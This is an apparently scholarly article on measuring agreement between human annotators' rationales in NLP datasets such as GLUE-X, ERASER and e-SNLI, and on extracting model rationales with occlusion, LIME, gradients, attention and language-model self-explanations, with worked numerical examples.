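The marked words do not reliably show whether two annotators reasoned alike, so high overlap between their rationales is weak evidence that they did. In one pair from *LiTEx*, two annotators both marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but one explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. The paper also shows annotators marking different words while giving essentially the same explanation.

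*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same categories to two datasets whose annotators had chosen their own labels. When all four annotators in a group agreed on the label, two of their explanations fell into the same category 76% of the time in one dataset and 62% in the other. Individual annotators also preferred different kinds of explanation. One relied on knowledge of how the world usually works in 54% of explanations, while another did so in 16%.

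Some 2026 studies treat such preferences as something a model can learn. In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) trained models to predict the label and explanation each of four annotators would give. Their "annotator-specific rationales" are one-sentence explanations, not marked words. The best model predicted the labels with an F1 of 93.9%, but its explanations were only moderately similar in meaning to the annotators' own, scoring about 53 on a scale where 100 means identical meaning.

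Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested whether a program could tell which of the same four annotators had written an explanation. It was right 57.3% of the time from a single annotation, where guessing would give 25%, and 96.4% of the time from groups of 50. This shows that the annotators had stable habits, but not necessarily that they reasoned differently, since simple features of writing style, such as length and the use of words like "might", identified the annotator 50.2% of the time.

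Annotators also sometimes change their reason for a label when the evidence changes. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) had five annotators judge each hypothesis against a caption and later against the photograph the caption described. The researchers compared the explanations for the 170 hypotheses on which the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 391 cases, an annotator kept the same label and gave reasons clear enough to compare, and the reasons differed in 157 of these cases (40%).

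People may mark words more consistently when they are given the reason in advance. For *LiTEx*, two people marked words in 201 e-SNLI items after reading the label and a worker's explanation. On average, the words they both marked made up 89% of all the words that either marked. Their overlap with the original e-SNLI marks was lower, at 66% and 71%, so people can still choose different words even when marking the same reason.

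## How agreement between annotators is measured, and why the figures differ so much

When two people mark different words for the same reason, their agreement score falls by an amount that depends on the formula used. Yang and colleagues report that the two GLUE-X annotators reached an F1 of 0.874 on IMDb reviews, 0.871 on Yelp and 0.840 on Amazon. Sullivan and colleagues also had participants mark IMDb reviews, and their alpha was around 0.3. F1 and alpha are calculated differently, so these figures alone don't show that the GLUE-X annotators agreed more.

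### Five scores for one pair of annotators

Suppose annotators A and B mark the example sentence like this:

| | This | film | is | not | funny | and | the | jokes | never | land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose annotator A marks five words and annotator B marks three of those five. With A as the reference, B's precision is 3/3, recall is 3/5, and F1 is 0.75.

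Jaccard overlap divides the number of words both annotators marked by the number at least one of them marked, which gives 3/5, or 0.60. It contains the same information as F1, because F1 = 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard overlap. A Jaccard overlap of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.75 therefore represent the same agreement, at least for a single text.

Cohen's kappa also counts the words that neither annotator marked. A and B made the same decision about eight of the ten words, so their observed agreement is 0.8. A marked 50% of the words and B marked 30%. If they had marked words at random at those rates, both would have marked a given word with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and both would have left it unmarked with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Their chance agreement is the sum, 0.5.

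kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.60

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

A and B disagree about two words in ten, so the observed disagreement is 0.2. To find the expected disagreement, we pool all twenty decisions, of which eight are "yes" and twelve are "no". Two decisions drawn at random from this pool differ with probability (2 × 8 × 12)/(20 × 19), or about 0.505. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.505, or 0.60. Kappa and alpha are usually close, as they are here.

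The fifth score, IOU F1, compares passages instead of single words. IOU stands for intersection over union, also called Jaccard overlap. DeYoung and colleagues count a passage as matched if its overlap with a passage in the other rationale is more than 0.5, and then calculate F1 from the matches. A marked "not funny" and "jokes never land", while B marked "not funny" and "never". The first passage matches exactly, but "never" is only one of the three words in "jokes never land", so the overlap is 1/3 and they don't match. Each annotator has one match out of two passages, so IOU F1 is 0.5. If B had marked "never land", the overlap would have been 2/3 and IOU F1 would have been 1.

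This score ignores small differences in where a passage begins and ends, but it is easy to misjudge which differences are small enough. Herrewijnen and colleagues give "a really nice film" and "really nice" as an example of a match. These share two words out of four, an overlap of exactly 0.5, so they don't match under DeYoung's definition, which requires more than 0.5.

### What the scores do with unmarked words

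All four scores that compare single words depend on how often four things happen. Let a be the number of words both annotators marked, b the number only A marked, c the number only B marked, and d the number neither marked. Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, writes F1 as

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

The formula shows why F1 is symmetric: swapping the annotators swaps b and c, and only their sum matters.

The formula also leaves out d, the number of words or passages that neither annotator marked. This is an advantage when d is hard to define. Evans points out that if annotators mark passages, even a text of limited length has no definite number of unmarked passages, because different people would divide it up differently. If the unit is the word, d can be counted.

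Ignoring d also prevents the more serious mistake of reporting high agreement between annotators who marked entirely different tokens. The linguist Artstein describes a text of over 19,000 tokens, about 200 of which belong to the phenomenon that annotators have to find. If two annotators each marked 200 tokens and had none in common, they would still agree on about 98% of the tokens. Their F1 would be 0 and their kappa slightly below 0.

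Kappa does use d, so it changes with the length of the text. Suppose the example sentence is part of a review with 90 other words, and neither A nor B marks any of them. F1 is still 0.75, but kappa rises from 0.60 to 0.74. The annotators' marks haven't changed, but they are less likely to agree on the same few words by chance out of 100 than out of ten. Evans shows the same effect with a = 227, b = 31 and c = 50, for which F1 is 0.849. Kappa is 0.675 when d is 192 and approaches F1 as d grows to nearly 40,000.

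For annotators who mark the same share of the text, we can work out the exact relation. Let p be that share, and let x be the share of words that both mark. Then F1 is 2x/(p + p), so x = p × F1. The rest follows from the definition of kappa:

observed = x + (1 − 2p + x) = 1 − 2p(1 − F1)

chance = p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (F1 − p) / (1 − p)

Two people who mark at random have an expected F1 of about p, which gives a kappa of 0. Alpha follows the same formula even if the annotators mark different amounts, with p as their average share. It also includes a correction that matters only for very short texts.

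### Chance correction does not explain the gap

Sullivan's participants often marked about 12% of the words. With p = 0.12, an F1 of 0.87 corresponds to a kappa of 0.75/0.88, or about 0.85. A kappa of 0.30 corresponds to an F1 of 0.30 × 0.88 + 0.12, or about 0.38, so the gap is still large on either scale.

The GLUE-X annotators may have marked more or less than 12% of the text, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between their agreement and that of Sullivan's participants. An F1 of 0.87 would correspond to a kappa of 0.30 only if they had marked about 81% of all words, which is implausible because they were only allowed to mark nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Either the GLUE-X annotators agreed far more closely than Sullivan's participants, or Yang and colleagues calculated F1 in an unusual way.

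Sullivan's result is the more typical of the two. Herrewijnen and colleagues list seven ways researchers have measured agreement on rationales, including Jaccard overlap, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. They conclude that agreement is often low and varies between annotators and tasks, although it is usually higher than random marking would produce.

### A lenient count from 2007

Zaidan and colleagues used a very forgiving measure, counting a marked passage as shared if the other annotator had marked even one word of it. For each pair of annotators, they also left out the reviews the two had labelled differently. The table gives the percentage of each person's passages that the others also marked, for the two students and two researchers whose speed they measured.

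| Passages marked by | Passages per review | Shared with Student 1 | Shared with Student 2 | Shared with Researcher 1 | Shared with Researcher 2 | Shared with anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 5.02 | – | 69.6% | 63.0% | 80.1% | 91.4% |
| Student 2 | 10.14 | 42.3% | – | 50.2% | 67.8% | 80.9% |
| Researcher 1 | 6.52 | 49.0% | 68.0% | – | 79.9% | 90.9% |
| Researcher 2 | 11.36 | 39.7% | 56.2% | 49.3% | – | 75.5% |

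The two percentages for each pair of annotators differ because some people marked much more than others. Researcher 2 also marked 80.1% of Student 1's passages, but Student 1 marked only 39.7% of Researcher 2's. Quoting only one percentage can therefore make agreement look high or low, depending on which of the two is quoted.

The two directions work like precision and recall, so their harmonic mean is comparable to F1. It is between 0.53 and 0.61 for all six pairs, well below the GLUE-X figures, even though one shared word was enough for a match and the annotators included two of the researchers who designed the task. If Zaidan and colleagues had counted individual words, the scores would probably have been even lower, since overlapping passages can contain many words that only one person marked.

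The last column is more encouraging, since at least three quarters of each person's passages overlapped with a passage marked by someone else. Most marks were therefore not peculiar to one annotator. The annotators chose from a similar pool of reasons but stopped marking at different points, as their relaxed guidelines allowed.

Two annotators can agree on which words matter most and still be limited to a low F1 because one marks more text than the other. In one of Sullivan's groups, the quartiles for the share of words marked were 8.8% and 18.2%. If one person marks 8.8% of the words and another marks those same words and others, for a total of 18.2%, their F1 is the highest possible for those amounts, but it is still just 2 × 8.8/(8.8 + 18.2), or 0.65.

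### Scoring annotators against their own majority

The ERASER benchmark has higher figures. DeYoung and colleagues report these for its film reviews, where they had collected exhaustive rationales, and for e-SNLI:

| Dataset | Annotators per text | Texts | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 96 | 0.693 | 0.989 | 0.799 | 0.712 |
| e-SNLI | 3 | 9,807 | 0.812 | 0.853 | 0.799 | 0.743 |

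They describe agreement as substantial or better on all the datasets for which they measured it. However, they compared each annotator with the majority vote on each token, rather than with the other annotators, and averaged the scores. This raises the scores because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority.

If a third annotator, C, marks "funny" and "jokes" in the example sentence, at least two of the three annotators have marked each of "not", "funny", "jokes" and "never", so these four words are the majority rationale.

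| Direct comparison | F1 | Comparison with the majority | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.75 | A | 0.89 |
| A and C | 0.57 | B | 0.86 |
| B and C | 0.40 | C | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.57 | Average | 0.80 |

The same marks give an average of 0.57 or 0.80, depending on the comparison. DeYoung and colleagues also report 0.80 for e-SNLI. Individual e-SNLI annotators may therefore have agreed only modestly with one another, though their direct F1 was not necessarily 0.57.

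Comparing annotators with their own majority inflates kappa as well as F1. Kappa's correction for chance is calculated as if the two rationales were independent, but each annotator's marks help determine the majority. If three people each marked a random 27% of the words, roughly the share marked in e-SNLI, they would have an F1 of 0.27 and a kappa of 0 when compared with one another, but an F1 of about 0.56 and a kappa of about 0.44 when compared with their majority.

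The e-SNLI rules also raise kappa slightly without changing F1. They did not let annotators mark the premise of a neutral pair, so the annotators automatically agree on every word in it, and these words add to d.

With only two annotators, a majority is harder to define, because a word that only one of them marked is a tie. The recall of 0.989 on film reviews suggests that DeYoung and colleagues excluded ties, so the majority contained only words that both annotators marked. Each annotator would then have marked all of the majority, giving a recall of 1, unless the two had no words in common and the program recorded a recall of 0. The standard deviation of 0.102 fits this explanation. It is almost the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average, so nearly every score must have been 0 or 1. One review out of 96 with no shared words would give almost exactly the published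 numbers.

If the majority was indeed the intersection, we can calculate an upper limit on the direct agreement between the two annotators. Each annotator's precision against the intersection is the share of her marks that the other also made, so the two figures are the precision and recall of a direct comparison. Their average is 0.693. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is never larger than the average, so the direct F1 was at most about 0.69, not 0.80. If the annotators marked about 19% of the text, as in the exhaustive validation data, the corresponding kappa is at most about 0.62 instead of 0.71.

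A and B from the start of this section show the same thing on a small scale. The words they both marked are "not", "funny" and "never". Measured against these three words, A has an F1 of 0.75 and B has an F1 of 1, for an average of 0.875. Their F1 against each other is only 0.75.

Even the corrected figure is much better than the 0.38 that corresponds to Sullivan's alpha. DeYoung and colleagues checked the first reviews their two annotators marked and asked for all the evidence, so the annotators didn't have to decide when to stop. But the same request made no visible difference to Sullivan's participants, who had much less training.

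### What could have raised agreement in GLUE-X

The part-of-speech rule may explain some of the gap, because people often disagree about function words. When Sullivan's participants could drag the mouse, 61.8% of the words they marked were nouns, verbs or adjectives. Suppose the rule excluded the other 38.2%, and no two participants ever agreed on any of those words. Deleting them would then raise F1 from 0.38 to 0.38/0.618, or about 0.62, which is still far below 0.87. Even this estimate is generous, partly because the deleted words include adverbs, which the GLUE-X annotators could mark.

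Telling people in advance which words they may mark could affect agreement more than deleting words afterwards, because it changes what they look for. In the closest thing to a test of this, one of Sullivan's groups had to click on individual words and mostly marked adjectives, nouns and verbs, but its alpha was only 0.38. That corresponds to an F1 of about 0.41 because the participants marked so few words.

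The rule also makes chance agreement more likely because annotators have fewer words to choose from. If half the words in a review are permitted and annotators mark 12% of all words, they mark 24% of the permitted ones. With p = 0.24, an F1 of 0.87 corresponds to a kappa of 0.83, so the effect is small.

Training probably matters more. The GLUE-X annotators were well qualified and worked from instructions and examples. For the labels, Yang and colleagues also ran a trial, then set a minimum level of agreement for each task based on its difficulty. They don't say whether a minimum applied to the rationales too. If it did, and annotators had to redo work that fell below it, agreement was high partly because work with low agreement wasn't accepted.

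The amount of work may also have raised agreement. Yang and colleagues sampled 18,000 reviews. Sullivan's participants needed about three minutes per review, so at that speed each annotator would have spent about 900 hours on the task. People who do the same thing for that long develop routines, such as marking the strongest adjective and its modifiers. Two people with the same examples and the same narrow set of permitted words could easily settle on similar routines. It is also possible that both of them marked only some of the reviews, and that the agreement figures come from those.

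With an F1 of 0.874, the two annotators must have marked similar amounts of text. If one rationale lies entirely within the other, the shorter is about 78% as long as the longer. If each contains words the other lacks, their lengths must be closer still. In the 2007 study, by contrast, the most thorough annotator marked more than twice as many passages as the least thorough.

The marking tool explains the difference in agreement less well. Yang and colleagues do not describe their tool, but in Sullivan's experiment, letting annotators mark text without dragging did not by itself raise agreement.

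None of this easily explains why the annotators in GLUE-X apparently agreed about as closely on the exact words as others did on the labels, where agreement averaged 0.857 across its 15 datasets. The label figure covers different tasks, some harder than sentiment, and may come from a different formula. Still, most researchers would expect something like the result of Sullivan's experiment, where agreement was nearly perfect on labels and poor on words.

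### Details that can change F1

Yang and colleagues say they used F1 but don't say what they counted or how they averaged it. Several common ways of doing this could give very different figures.

Agreement might have been measured over words or passages. If one annotator marks "so unbelievably bad" and the other marks "unbelievably bad", token F1 is 0.8, but IOU F1 is 1. Larger units can also make the annotators' task easier. The ERASER figure closest to GLUE-X's is an F1 of 0.871 for FEVER, the dataset of factual claims, where annotators mark whole sentences and so cannot disagree about where a phrase ends. That figure covers only 24 texts.

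A program might also compare lists of marked words without their positions. Suppose a review contains "bad" four times, and one annotator marks only the first while the other marks only the last. Their F1 is 0 if positions count and 1 if they do not. This choice would matter most for IMDb, because long reviews repeat words.

How F1 is averaged across reviews can matter just as much. Suppose two annotators mark the same two words in a short review. In a long review, they mark 20 words each, but only eight are the same. F1 is 1 for the short review and 0.4 for the long one, so the average is 0.70. If we pool the marks from both reviews before calculating F1, each annotator has marked 22 words, 10 of them shared, and F1 is 0.45.

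Researchers may also calculate agreement before or after annotators discuss and correct their marks, and may compare annotators with each other or with a merged rationale, as in ERASER. There is no evidence that any of these choices raised the GLUE-X figures. But without knowing which ones Yang and colleagues made, a reader cannot safely compare their F1 of 0.87 with one from another paper.

The figures also come from a single pair of people. They are based on thousands of reviews, so they should be very precise for that pair, but they are little help in predicting whether a third person would have marked the same words. I read them as evidence that two trained annotators can apply a narrow rule consistently.

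### Agreement after checking a language model's suggestions

Two papers from 2026 report agreement as high as that of GLUE-X. *Learning to Explain* reports an alpha of 0.84 on SST-2, and *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues) gives the same figure. The average rationale has three words and the texts have around 19, so p, the share of words marked, is about 0.16, and an alpha of 0.84 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.87.

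According to the appendices of both papers, a language model generated the rationales, and the two annotators independently verified them for 195 sentences. The main text of each paper describes the annotators as working independently, which sounds as if they had marked the sentences from scratch. Both papers also report an alpha of 0.64 for 51 ungrammatical sentences. Since the lead author, the numbers and the description are the same, this is almost certainly one measurement published twice, so the second paper does not confirm the first.

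Two annotators who verify a model's suggestions don't see each other's corrections, but they aren't fully independent, because both see the same suggestions. If the model marks "not funny" and "never land" in the example sentence, A might accept this and B might add "jokes". Their F1 would be 8/9, or 0.89. If both accepted every suggestion without reading the sentence, their F1 and alpha would be 1. Alpha doesn't correct for this, because chance agreement is calculated on the assumption that only the text could have led the annotators to the same words.

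Some evidence suggests that people would not have chosen the same words unprompted. To develop the instructions for the language model, the researchers compared its rationales with ones that people had marked by hand. With the best instructions, F1 on SST-2 was between 0.66 and 0.69, depending on how they averaged it. Precision was 0.58, so people had left unmarked about four in ten of the words the model marked. The two verifiers agreed with each other much more closely. They may have removed the same unnecessary words, or left many of them in because each seemed acceptable once the model had suggested it.

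If the verifiers made many corrections and mostly made the same ones, the high alpha reflects shared judgement, but if they made few, it mostly reflects the suggestions they all started from. The papers' accounts of agreement don't include the number of suggestions the verifiers changed. Researchers could also test the two explanations by having other people mark some of the same sentences without suggestions and comparing the two groups.

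Annotators can also share a starting point without a language model. The 89% overlap in *LiTEx* (an F1 of about 0.94) came from people who already knew the reason but found the words themselves. Such high agreement is useful for locating the words that express a given reason, but it does not measure how often people would have thought of that reason on their own.

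## How a model's rationale is extracted and made comparable with a human one

To compare a model's rationale with an annotator's, researchers need a set of words from each. The annotator marks these words directly, but a classifier normally outputs only a score for each label. Most extraction methods therefore give every token an attribution score, a number representing its influence on the output, and then use a rule to turn these scores into a rationale. Some models output the rationale words directly, without attribution scores.

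### Removing words and measuring the change

Occlusion needs only a text, a label and a model that one can run repeatedly. A program records the model's score for the label, replaces a word or phrase with blank placeholders, and records the score again. The fall is the attribution score:

score of p = s(text) − s(text with p masked)

Here p is the word or phrase and s is the model's score for the label. Our hypothetical classifier from earlier gave the example sentence a 0.95 probability of being negative, and a 0.80 probability without "not funny", so occlusion gives "not funny" a score of 0.15.

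That is low for a phrase that can support the label alone, because the classifier can still use "the jokes never land".

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, describe a different problem, caused by negation. Deleting "interesting" from "not interesting" makes the phrase less negative, so occlusion scores "interesting" as a negative word. They count this as a mistake because the word is negative only in combination with "not". But the mistake can bring the model's rationale closer to a human one, since an annotator who marks complete phrases would also mark "interesting".

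Their own method, sampling and occlusion, measures what a phrase contributes whatever its neighbours happen to be. A language model writes several replacements for the words around the phrase. The program then masks the phrase in each version and averages the falls. Jin and colleagues replaced ten neighbouring words and drew 20 samples, which in our short example would change everything except "not funny". Here are three such samples, with invented probabilities for the negative label:

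| Sampled text | With "not funny" | With it masked | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The script is not funny but the cast is charming | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| The lead is not funny and he sings twice | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| It was not funny and it ran for two hours | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The average fall is 0.45, three times the score from plain occlusion, because the second reason is no longer there to take over.

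### The GLUE-X method

Yang and colleagues took their importance score for GLUE-X from this work. In plain notation it is

importance of p = average over sampled texts t of [s(t) − s(t with p masked)]

where p is a phrase of up to three words and s(t) is the model's logit for the correct label, meaning its raw score before conversion to a probability. In the example "This movie was so unbelievably bad", masking the last three words should lower the logit far more than masking "movie".

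GLUE-X calls the technique "sensitivity of contextual decomposition", which is confusing because its formula only compares outputs before and after masking, making it a form of sampling and occlusion. Contextual decomposition, which Jin and colleagues also improved, splits the values inside a network into a part that comes from the phrase and a part that involves other words.

Yang and colleagues do not make clear whether they sample whole documents or only the words around a phrase. They write that they sample documents containing the same phrase, but their explanation of the formula mentions replacing a context of length N around it, as in the original method. If they sample whole documents, "not funny" has much the same importance in every review, because nothing else from the review enters the calculation. If they replace only the neighbouring words, the rest of the review still affects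 the result. Jin and colleagues also tried sampling from existing texts instead of a language model, and found that longer phrases often do not occur anywhere else, which brings the result closer to plain occlusion. The GLUE-X paper also omits N and the number of samples.

The paper is also unclear about which phrases the method scores. It describes p as starting with "negative limitations", and the masked token as starting with a "negative pronoun (un-, non-, etc.)", though these are prefixes. If this description is literal, the method would score "unbelievably bad" but not "dull", and many reviews would have no model rationale. However, the example of masking "movie" suggests that the method scores other phrases too.

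"Bad", "unbelievably bad" and "so unbelievably bad" each get a score, but the paper gives no rule for combining these scores or for deciding which are high enough to mark a phrase as part of the rationale. The published results still allow an estimate of the model rationales' length, because recall divided by precision gives their length relative to the human ones. For the sentiment reviews, average recall is between 2.8 and 3.5 times average precision, depending on the model, so the model rationales were probably about three times as long as the human ones. This estimate is rough because it uses a ratio of averages.

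The annotators could mark only four parts of speech, but it is unclear whether the same rule applied to the models. If it did not, any word outside those four, such as "the", would always count as an error in a model's rationale.

### LIME

Occlusion removes one phrase at a time from the full text. LIME, which Wagner and Foster used on restaurant and laptop reviews, removes many random combinations of words. Mihaila and colleagues set out the standard procedure. For each shortened copy of the text, the program records which words are present (1) or absent (0) and the probability the classifier gives to the label. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the probability from the ones and zeros, choosing the weights that minimise

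sum over copies of closeness × (classifier's probability − formula's prediction)²

Copies more similar to the original count more. The weight of each word in the fitted formula is its attribution score.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that LIME treats "not funny" and "jokes never land" as two units, ignores the other words, and counts all copies equally:

| "not funny" | "jokes never land" | Probability of negative |
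|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The average probability is 0.925 with "not funny" present and 0.65 without it, so the phrase's LIME weight is 0.275. The weight of "jokes never land" is 0.875 − 0.70, or 0.175. Occlusion would give them only 0.15 and 0.05. LIME weights each phrase more heavily because some of its copies lack the other one.

The shortened copies are often ungrammatical. Mihaila and colleagues give the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad", and argue that classifiers respond unreliably to such fragments. In their variant, LIME-LLM, a language model fills the gaps with fluent text and leaves the other words unchanged. Each explanation uses 20 new texts, half meant to preserve the label and half meant to reverse it. The prompt has to forbid synonyms, because a language model asked to reverse the label may replace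 "terrible" with "poor" instead of "great". The method avoids broken sentences, but it makes the attribution scores depend on the language model's choice of words as well, and the match with human rationales changed when the researchers used a different language model.

### Gradients, relevance and attention

Occlusion and LIME use only the model's inputs and outputs. Other methods use its internal values and often need less computation because they do not have to run the model on many altered texts.

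Gradients measure how the label's score responds to small changes in the numbers that represent each token. Suppose "funny" is represented by two numbers, 0.5 and −1.0, with gradients of 0.2 and 0.6. The saliency method uses only the size of the gradients, for example by adding their absolute values to get 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Input×Gradient multiplies each number by its gradient and adds the results: 0.5 × 0.2 + (−1.0) × 0.6 = −0.5. The two methods can rank the same word very differently because saliency ignores direction, so a word that counts against the label can score as highly as one that supports it.

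In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) applied both methods to language models that answer in words. They put the text and the possible labels in a prompt and calculated how each input token affected the label word in the answer.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from the output. It divides the answer's score among the units in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the tokens. If a unit with a relevance of 4 received 0.6 from one unit and 0.2 from another, those units get relevances of 3 and 1. Parts of a network that do more than add up their inputs need special rules. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* used several, and chose a different one for the language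 model Mistral because it gave more faithful results. Because the rules vary, a study that reports only that it used "LRP" has not fully specified its method.

With language models, the same paper found that gradient methods and LRP often give the highest scores to formatting tokens, such as the invisible one that opens every text. This token may well matter to the model's processing, but no annotator could have marked it. Before comparing the scores with a human rationale, researchers have to discard those for everything outside the review, including the instructions in the prompt.

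Attention weights are the easiest to extract, because the model has already calculated them. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020) takes them from BERT, which classifies a text from a special marker placed at the start. It uses the marker's attention weights on each token in the second-to-last layer, averaged over BERT's attention heads. But a high weight on one word may reflect information from other words, as with the LSTM's attention to full stops. This is one reason DeYoung and colleagues warn that attention weights do not generally give faithful explanations.

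### Models that classify from selected words alone

One can also build a model so that its answer can depend only on a selection of words. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola did this in 2016 with two networks, which Jain and colleagues describe. The first network reads the whole text and gives each token a probability of selection. A random draw turns these probabilities into a yes or no for each token. The second network sees only the selected tokens and predicts the label. The two learn together from labelled texts, without human rationales, by reducing the prediction error plus a penalty for long or scattered selections. In the version that Jain and colleagues used, the penalty is

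a × max(0, share of tokens selected − d) + b × (number of switches / (L − 1))

where d is the desired share, L is the length of the text, and a switch is a place where a selected token stands next to an unselected one. The constants a and b set how much each part counts. If the model selects "not funny" and "never land" from the example sentence, it selects 40% of the tokens and switches three times. With d at 20%, the penalty is 0.2a + 0.33b. Selecting only "never land" would cost 0.11b, because it meets the target length and has a single switch.

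Training is difficult because the draws are all-or-nothing, so a small adjustment to the first network does not affect the second smoothly. Jain and colleagues found that results varied a lot between runs and that the model tended to select either the whole text or none of it.

Their alternative, FRESH, trains the parts separately:

1. Train a classifier on full texts and calculate attribution scores for its predictions, for example from attention or gradients.
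2. Keep the highest-scoring words of each text and discard the rest.
3. Train a new classifier on the remaining words only.

On film reviews, the new classifier predicted labels with an F1 of 0.94 from 30% of the words, compared with 0.95 for a classifier given the full text. The selected words are a faithful explanation of the new classifier in the sense that it received no others, even if the scores from the first step were poor. But they do not explain why they were selected or how the new classifier used them. For example, a classifier given "film" and "not funny" might still rely on "film".

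In both designs, researchers can also train the selector on human rationales. The model's overlap with human rationales then partly measures how well it learned to imitate them, so its score should not be compared directly with that of a model trained only on labels.

### Asking a language model for the words

When a language model is asked for a self-explanation, the prompt determines which label it justifies and in what form it gives its evidence. For sentence pairs, Fayyaz and colleagues gave the model the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label, and asked for the most important words as a list separated by vertical bars. The model therefore justified the correct label even if it would have chosen another. In *A Systematic Comparison*, the model first classified a film review as positive or negative. Only correct classifications were followed by a second prompt, which requested "a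 maximum of x individual words" as evidence, in a structured list.

Fayyaz and colleagues show what the lists look like for the premise "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" and the hypothesis "There are ten children playing", a contradiction:

| Source | Words given |
|---|---|
| Human annotation | Five; ten |
| Mistral-7B | Five children; ten children |
| Llama-3-8B | children; playing |
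| GPT-4 Turbo | children; ten |

Mistral's two items contain four words, so a program has to split the phrases before counting. The lists also don't give word positions, and "children" occurs in both sentences. If the program marks one occurrence for GPT-4 Turbo, the rationale has two tokens and an F1 of 0.50 with the human one. If it marks both, precision falls to 1/3 and F1 to 0.40.

Models also return words not in the text. Suppose a model returns "unfunny", "never" and "land" for the example sentence. If the program ignores "unfunny", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. If it counts the word as a wrong selection, F1 is 0.57. The researcher could also match "unfunny" to "not funny", but that would be correcting the model's rationale. Fayyaz and colleagues report invented words, wrong numbers of words, and commas where they had asked for vertical bars. They adapted their program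 to each model's output, which is sensible but makes some of the score depend on the clean-up.

The length of a self-explanation is hard to control. Fayyaz and colleagues used one prompt that set no length and another that asked for exactly as many words as people had marked in that text. The second prompt makes the comparison less dependent on length, but it also gives the model information about the human rationale that it would not have in ordinary use. Even then, the model might return a different number of words than requested.

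### Turning attribution scores into a rationale

The human and model rationales should explain the same label. Yang and colleagues calculated importance for the correct label, as did Fayyaz and colleagues in their comparison with people. If a classifier wrongly calls a review positive, this method picks out the words that pulled it towards "negative", the label it rejected. Mihaila and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only texts the classifier had labelled correctly, but such a test cannot show how the model's reasons differ from people's when it makes a mistake.

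The scores must also refer to the same units as the marks. Annotators mark whole words, while many models split rarer words into pieces. Suppose a model splits "unbelievably" into three pieces with scores of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.05, and gives "bad" a score of 0.30. Jain and colleagues added up the attention weights of a word's pieces, which favours words with many pieces. Here, adding gives "unbelievably" 0.40 and ranks it above "bad", whereas taking the average (0.13) or the highest score (0.25) would rank "bad" first.

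Top-k selection then keeps the k highest-scoring words. Let the example sentence have these invented attribution scores:

| This | film | is | not | funny | and | the | jokes | never | land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

If the annotator marked "not", "funny", "never" and "land", the same scores give very different results:

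| k | Word added | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 2 | funny | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | never | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 4 | jokes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | film | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 6 | land | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 10 | all the rest | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

A fixed k, such as five words, is easy to apply but does not suit a dataset with both one-line and two-page reviews. Setting k to a share of the text adjusts it for length, but rounding matters in short sentences. A quarter of ten words is 2.5, and F1 is 0.67 if we round down and 0.86 if we round up.

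Many researchers base k on human rationales. Jain and colleagues used the average share of the text that people had marked in each dataset, rounded to the nearest 10%, and 20% where there were no human rationales. Estimates of that average vary. They put it at 31% for film reviews, well above even the 19.10% in the ERASER statistics for exhaustive marks.

For each text, Fayyaz and colleagues set k to the number of words people had marked in it. Precision, recall and F1 are then always equal, as in the row for k = 4, because both rationales have the same length. This is a good way to compare extraction methods with each other, but like Wagner and Foster's best-matching lengths, it requires knowing the human rationale.

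Top-k selection can also leave scattered words, so Jain and colleagues tried keeping the unbroken stretch of k words with the highest total score. For k = 4 in the example, that is "film is not funny", which totals 0.66. It reads better than "not", "funny", "jokes" and "never", but F1 falls from 0.75 to 0.50 because all the words must come from one place. When people saw only the words that FRESH had kept from 100 film reviews, they labelled 92% of the reviews correctly from unbroken stretches and 87% from scattered words. A selection that overlaps less with the human rationale can therefore be more useful to a reader.

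### Scoring without a cut-off

A researcher can avoid choosing k by scoring the whole ranking. DeYoung and colleagues do this in ERASER with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Lowering the cut-off step by step expands the rationale from one word to the whole text, and the curve plots precision against recall at each step. The area is 1 if every word the annotator marked ranks above every unmarked word.

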